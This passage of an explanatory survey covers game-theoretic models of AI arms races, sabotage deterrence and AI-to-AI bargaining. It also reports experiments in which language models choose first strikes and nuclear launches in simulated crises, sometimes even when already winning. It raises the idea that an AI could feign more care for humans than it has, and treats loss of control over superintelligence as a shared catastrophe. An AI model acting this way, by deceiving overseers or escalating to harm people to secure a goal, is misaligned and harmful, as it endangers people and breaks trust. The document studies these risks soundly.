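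An AI's aims might also not conflict with human ones. Salib and Goldstein make conflict a condition of their model. In the separate paper, Goldstein supports this assumption with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources. Many AIs would therefore have a reason to want what humans have, but an AI that also cares about people has a reason not to take it.

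How much the AI would have to care about humans depends on the payoffs. Suppose it values each unit that humans receive at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own. Leaving peaceful humans alone is then worth 3 + 3*a* to it (in thousands), and attacking them is worth 5, so it will leave them alone if *a* is above 2/3. If humans attack, giving way is worth 5*a* and fighting is worth 1 + *a*, so it will give way if *a* is above 1/4. Between these values, the AI would play as in the game of chicken, exploiting peaceful humans but yielding to an attack. Imperfect alignment could therefore be enough to prevent an attack by the AI, but people would have to judge *a* from its behaviour, and an AI that cared little might act as if it cared more.

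### A race between two states

States may come into conflict over who builds AGI first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this contest between the United States and China. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the contest less stable. In the last model, the growing risk of a disaster that would harm both countries could give them reason to cooperate.

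An example with invented payoffs shows how the early steps can have these effects. T is now the payoff from sabotaging a rival that does not sabotage in return.

| What is at stake | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive weapon | 10 | 3 | 1 | −5 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas, but with the weapon, a player gains 7 instead of 2 by sabotaging a peaceful rival and loses 6 instead of 1 by being the only one to hold back.

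Root finds that repetition makes matters worse, although it usually helps cooperation. The table suggests one possible reason. Permanent retaliation can deter sabotage in the top row when the discount factor is at least 1/2, but in the bottom row the discount factor must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If the weapon lets the winner prevent retaliation altogether, the threat of it cannot deter sabotage.

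A decisive weapon can also give states a motive to strike. Suppose each state has an even chance of finishing first, which brings T, while finishing second brings S. With a decisive weapon at stake, the race is worth 2.5 on average. Striking the rival's project reduces the attacker's payoff by 2 but raises its chance of finishing first to 80 per cent, so the strike is worth 5. With only economic growth at stake, the race is still worth 2.5, but the strike is worth 2, so neither state should attack.

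### When both states could lose

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, examines the kind of shared risk that Root adds last. Two states can each pause or race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If both pause, each gets 0. If one or both race, the winner may lose control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. If the winner keeps control, it takes something worth W from the loser.

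Let W be the value of winning the race, q the chance that the winner loses control, and D the harm if that happens. Racing against a state that has paused is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than pausing only if q is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is an assurance game. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 per cent.

According to the post, an agreement to pause is feasible above this line, provided each side can verify that the other is keeping it. The same payoffs determine how much assurance each side would need. The table assumes that D is nine times W.

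| Chance of losing control | Game | Chance that the rival races, above which racing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing is always better |
| 15% | Assurance game | 37% |
| 20% | Assurance game | 56% |
| 30% | Assurance game | 74% |

When q is between 10 and about 18 per cent, both states would prefer a mutual pause, but racing is still the risk-dominant choice. To pause, they also need to agree about the danger. A government that puts q at 5 per cent will race even if its rival puts q at 30 per cent and would gladly stop.

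Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions often used to justify racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race risks war between great powers and loss of control over the superintelligence. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" and that states should cooperate to control development.

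*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy their systems even though the risks outweigh the expected gains. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, and the danger is linked to how quickly the players deploy.

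The payoffs in the post help explain how both conclusions are possible. If a rival is certain to race, pausing does not reduce the chance of disaster, because somebody will build the AI anyway. A worse disaster therefore gives a state no additional reason to pause. It does give a reason if a second competitor adds to the danger. Suppose each state that races creates a separate 20 per cent chance of disaster, so that two create a 36 per cent chance. With W at 1 and D at 9, a state facing a rival that is certain to race gets −3.24 on average by racing and −2.6 by pausing, so pausing is better.

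*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. Liability would make the company that deploys an AI bear more of the expected damage in advance, though a state might protect a company it wants to succeed.

Salib and Goldstein point to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which many governments agreed that failures to control AI could pose substantial risks. The forum post mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken about loss of control, though its author is unsure how significant his remarks are. Statements like these may bring estimates of q closer together, but they provide little of the assurance that the table shows is needed, because a state that intended to keep racing could make them too.

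### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could prevent a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The three consider it easy enough that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position.

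The two kinds of deterrence differ in timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that waits until a rival's AI project has succeeded might be too late. It therefore has to sabotage the project preventively, based on a forecast of what the project will become.

Such forecasts can be wrong. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and foreign intelligence agencies flag about 90 per cent of such bids but also about 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be bids for dominance, so a state that attacked every flagged project would mostly attack ordinary ones.

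The threat must also be believable. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival succeeded, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that. Sabotage then saves the state 50 units on average. If the state would lose 1,000 units in a war, sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance that it leads to war is below 5 per cent. A covert cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory probably would not.

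Critics of MAIM focus on this difference. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

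Better security could also bring an attack forward, because a rival may see the time before it is in place as the last chance to sabotage a project without using missiles. This pressure would add to existing disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Making defeat less damaging would weaken the fear behind both racing and sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's new weapons, whoever is ahead. In the forum post's game, suppose the chance of losing control is 15 per cent and resilience removes four-fifths of the loser's loss. A state should then race only if it thinks its rival is at least about 50 per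 cent likely to race, compared with 37 per cent without resilience. Resilience would not help against the shared disaster of losing control unless it also protected people from an uncontrolled AI.

### Commitments between AI systems

Two AI systems could make commitments that humans cannot, which might let them solve problems that governments fail to solve. An AI might be able to show another system the program that will make its decisions. A government can promise restraint, but it cannot let others inspect its thinking or guarantee how its successors will behave.

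In the valley's prisoner's dilemma, suppose North is an AI programmed to hold if South's program is identical to its own and to strike otherwise. If South can verify this, it does best to adopt the same program. Both then hold and get 3, without needing a court or a second meeting to enforce cooperation. Any other program would get South at most 1.

Such commitments could also make a rising side's promises believable. In the earlier example, fighting at once was worth 5.6 to North and 2.4 to South. If South could build its later self to always give North a share worth 6 in total, both would do better than by fighting.

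DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how systems might reach such commitments and how the commitments might go wrong. The systems first decide how to bargain, and only then exchange demands. Each may commit to a program whose demands depend on the other's program. One example program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the two sides disagree.

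Before bargaining, a system can commit to limits on its future program, or learn or avoid learning what the other side has committed to. It might also train itself to have a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what it originally valued. It might hand its decisions to a successor with known principles, or use interpretability tools, which examine how an AI works internally, to prove what it will do.

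If one system demands 50 per cent of a resource and the other has locked in a demand for 70 per cent, they may fight even though both would have preferred almost any deal. The temptation to commit first makes this more likely. The table below uses invented numbers. In it, a firm system demands 70 per cent and a flexible one accepts what remains, while two flexible systems split the resource evenly.

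| | South is flexible | South is firm |
|---|---|---|
| North is flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| North is firm | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

This is a game of chicken. If North commits first and South learns of it, South should give way. South might therefore refuse to receive the message, so that North cannot influence it by committing. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, because the other system may do the same. If neither can see the other's commitment and both randomize as in the mixed equilibrium, both are firm with probability 4/9, and each gets about 36.7 on average.

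A commitment to renegotiate could prevent the fight. If the two systems always fell back on an even split when both were firm, each would be firm and get 50. If the fallback gave each only 35, being firm would be the better choice whatever the other did, and both would end up with 35, slightly less than before. Making conflict less destructive can therefore encourage the demands that cause it, and leave both systems worse off unless the fallback is good enough.

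DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, the systems have no private information, and no third party is involved. He does not expect private information to change which remedies look most promising. Goldstein's argument casts some doubt on this, at least for conflicts that start because each side overestimates its strength. A system might also show a genuine program that does not control all its weapons. However, DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems reach an equilibrium or predict each other well, so his model can describe wars that both would regret.

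For AI systems that expand and then meet, the main difficulty may be timing. In the earlier example of two agents 1,000 light years apart, matching programs could have kept both from arming, but each agent needed to receive the other's program by about year 444, the latest that weapons built at home could leave. A program sent from one home to the other when expansion began would arrive in year 1,000, as the frontiers met. The agents would have had to send their programs more than five centuries before either began expanding.

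Colonies that could make both weapons and binding commitments would have more time. Each frontier would receive the other home's message in about year 667, about 333 years before contact. Until that message arrived, each system would have to guess the other's commitments when choosing its own. If both guessed wrong, they could meet with demands that neither could still change.

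## How trained agents behave in these games

Most of the models so far are used to calculate what a rational agent should do. Researchers have also put artificial agents into similar games and counted how often they attack. The earliest of these agents learned by trial and error to remove a rival. In newer experiments, large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) receive the rules as text and generate a move.

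### Learning to remove a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents gathered apples on a grid. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a fixed number of steps. An agent could also fire a beam that removed its rival from the game for a fixed time after two hits. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to gather apples without competition while the rival was gone.

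These agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. After 40 million training steps, they fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose one apple grows every five steps and a lone agent could pick them all, so two agents who share get 0.1 apples each per step. An attacker that spends ten steps aiming without picking gives up one apple. It gains 2.5 extra apples if the rival is removed for 25 steps, but only half an apple if the rival is removed for 5. If apples grew faster than two agents could pick them, the attacker would gain nothing by removing the rival.

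Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, unless apples were very plentiful. This agrees with the earlier model in which more patient players have more reason to launch a strike that eliminates the other side, even though in this game the rival always came back.

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and larger networks were better at learning difficult skills. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Hunting as a pair was the harder skill in that game, so larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

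Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones to estimate the payoffs T, R, P and S. When these payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, so the agents had reason to fire both for gain and for safety. But the kind of fear Schelling described could not have driven their firing, because each agent treated the other as part of its environment and never reasoned about what the other expected.

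*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used the original game to test a method for learning to cooperate. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a six-player version that keeps the beam, but apples grow back only near other apples, so overpicking can permanently empty a patch. Firing at a greedy rival might save the patch, so it is no longer a clear sign of aggression.

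*OpenSocialJax* (2026) gives five agents similar rules as written instructions. An agent hit by the beam loses 12 steps plus the time it takes to walk back, and the instructions state that nobody gains or loses points from a hit. An agent that can read these instructions could work out, before its first move, the value of removing a rival, whereas the 2017 agents had to discover it.

### Language models that may attack or wait

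Language models receive no reward when they play; their instructions only describe the payoffs. Their training data may also include a great deal about the game. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that early studies, including *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) by Akata and colleagues, found that models differed in their habits of cooperation and defection.

Payne also describes a 2025 study he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents that took advantage of them. Such tournaments have been famous since Axelrod's, so the models may have recalled known strategies as well as working out their own.

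*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game closer to a first strike. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

He also tried three variations and ran 20 games per model in each version, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

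| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Agents know there are ten periods | Agents can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the attacking agents had seen anything of their opponents. The experiment therefore mostly measures a model's first move against an unfamiliar opponent.

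The wording of the payoffs may explain much of the difference between models. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of giving numbers, to keep the models from doing arithmetic on arbitrary values, and did not state whether payoffs add up over time. If they do, with the usual values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 90 per cent chance of another period, lasting peace is worth 30 and a lone attack only 5, because the attack ends the game. An agent that expects a peaceful opponent to stay peaceful should then attack only if it thinks the chance that the opponent will attack immediately is above 96 per cent. If the ranking instead describes the result of the whole game, attacking is better whatever the other side does.

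The models may have understood the game differently, and their written explanations fit these two readings. Sonnet wrote about giving up a continuing stream of good outcomes for a single better one. GPT-5 wrote that attacking would guarantee that it avoided the worst payoff.

When the games had a known limit of ten periods, all 80 ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. This is consistent with backward induction, and Gemini named that argument before applying it. The models' play looks more like the textbook answer than like human behaviour, since the two RAND colleagues who played a hundred rounds in 1950 did not play this way.

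Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because there are more agents that might attack. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacks at the start with probability 0.5, two of them have a war in 75 per cent of games and three in 87.5 per cent, though no agent has become more aggressive. The same calculation for all four models gives an overall rate of about 71 per cent with three agents, up from 65 per cent with two. The rest of the rise to 81.3 per cent comes mainly from Sonnet, which had six wars in 20 games with three agents and none with two.

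When agents could send messages, first-period wars fell from 51 games to 33, even though neither agent could read the other's messages until the second period. Reassuring words therefore cannot have caused the drop. The agents may have held back because they expected to talk, or because the mention of messages in their instructions made the game seem friendlier. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, the players speak before they decide.

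Chupilkin sorted the models' explanations by their main argument. In the basic game, 28 per cent were about precaution or preemption and 51 per cent about cooperating because the game might continue. The first figure understates how often attackers cited precaution or preemption, because about five-sixths of the explanations came from games without a war. Those games lasted ten periods, while most wars lasted only one. No category covered attacking for gain, so the shares can't be used to count opportunistic attacks. In the game with three agents, GPT-5 gave both gain and precaution as reasons, explaining that attacking brings the best result if the others are peaceful and avoids the worst if they are not.

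### Simulated nuclear crises

Earlier wargames had raised concern about escalation. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

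In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. That count includes threats against cities, which rank above a limited strike on the scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one.

The scoring may explain the lack of concessions. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Combat wore down forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Nuclear use also rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated in only four of the 28 cases where a model reached the tactical level and the opponent had another turn.

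One scenario directly tested fear of a first strike. Payne told each model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, on the grounds that its chance to preempt was disappearing. The instructions had supplied the fear behind this attack and almost dictated the decision.

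Claude played the same scenario against Gemini and reacted differently. It noted that its intelligence had significant gaps, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won, so the instructions alone did not determine the outcome. But the 21 games were spread over seven scenarios, and about three games per scenario is too few to tell a model's disposition from chance.

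Preventive reasoning appeared in every game about a rising and a declining power. The models' briefing again encouraged this reasoning by describing the crisis as the rising power's moment to challenge the established order and warning the declining power that looking weak would speed its decline.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadline, but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In one deadline game, for example, he also told the models that defeat would destroy their political system and that they had to consider all options.

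### Attacking a rival that cannot retaliate

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed fear of retaliation from the decision to strike. A model advises a country, Alpha, in the last of ten rounds of a contest with Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates Beta and wins the game at once. In the instructions, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is nothing about civilians or ethics.

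Alpha is in one of three positions: losing, level, or so far ahead that it will win without launching. Touchent ran each combination of model, position and language 30 times, and the table gives the share of runs in which the model launched.

| Model | Losing, English | Level, English | Far ahead, English | Far ahead, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
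| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

A launch by an agent that is already far ahead is neither preemptive nor preventive. In one such run, Sonnet said that launching would remove all remaining uncertainty at no risk. The launch made a victory it had been told to secure slightly more certain, and its instructions gave it no reason to value anything else.

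GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's game, but it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The two tests differ in many ways. For example, opponents in Payne's games could retaliate, and his description of the most extreme action mentioned population centres, while Touchent's described only the elimination of Beta. GPT-5.2's 100 per cent launch rate in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it would act in another.

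Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic board game. Some launches may therefore reflect only a willingness to win at board games.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects on Sonnet. When Alpha was far ahead, telling Sonnet to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced a rate of 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the suffering caused by nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it against the training data.

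These swings weaken confidence in any attack rate measured with a single prompt, including Chupilkin's. He replies that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from, and that his comparisons between versions hold for all four models. The comparisons are more reliable than the rates, but each version also changed the wording, as the result for messages shows.

### Civilizations with assigned beliefs

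In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation in which language models run civilizations that can hide, fight or collaborate. Messages take longer to travel between civilizations that are farther apart, so each side acts on old information. A civilization can share technology with others, which speeds its growth but takes resources from its military. It can also launch a war of annihilation to seize what others have.

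The simulation includes much that the formal models of first contact leave out, but it is a poor test of whether such agents would strike first. Each civilization follows pacifism, militarism or isolationism, and Xue and colleagues define militarism as including preemptive aggression. A second program checks every decision and rejects those that do not fit the civilization's current belief, so a militarist civilization that attacks is following instructions.

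Changes of belief would be more informative, because a civilization may switch worldviews if that seems to help it survive. If a pacifist civilization turned militarist after detecting a neighbour, that would be closer to what the Dark Forest argument predicts. Even then, the model might be repeating a story. One of the paper's illustrations includes the Zerg, the Borg and the Trisolarans, all invaders in popular fiction, and the Trisolarans come from Liu's own novels.

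### From games to deployed systems

All these experiments listed attacking as a possible move. A deployed AI system would usually have to notice for itself that it could disable a rival, then find a way to do it with the tools it had. The games do not test whether a model would look for such an opportunity, or whether it would behave differently if it believed the consequences were real.

There are also too few runs to detect rare attacks. If a model struck in 1 per cent of decisions, 30 runs would contain no strike about 74 per cent of the time, but the model would almost certainly strike at least once in a thousand decisions. Opus never launched when it was far ahead, which is therefore good evidence that it seldom launches in that game, but not enough to justify giving it control of a weapon.

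A model's explanation is uncertain evidence of its motive. Chupilkin warns that these explanations are text produced under instructions, not a direct view of how the model decided. Taking away the opponent's ability to attack, the test suggested earlier for the human button-pressing game, would give better evidence.

The experiments most closely resemble the use of a model as an adviser, which also involves reading a briefing and writing a recommendation. Because the models are sensitive to wording, an official who writes in a briefing that the chance to act is disappearing may receive advice to strike that only repeats that assumption. The official could easily check this by asking again without that sentence, or in another language.
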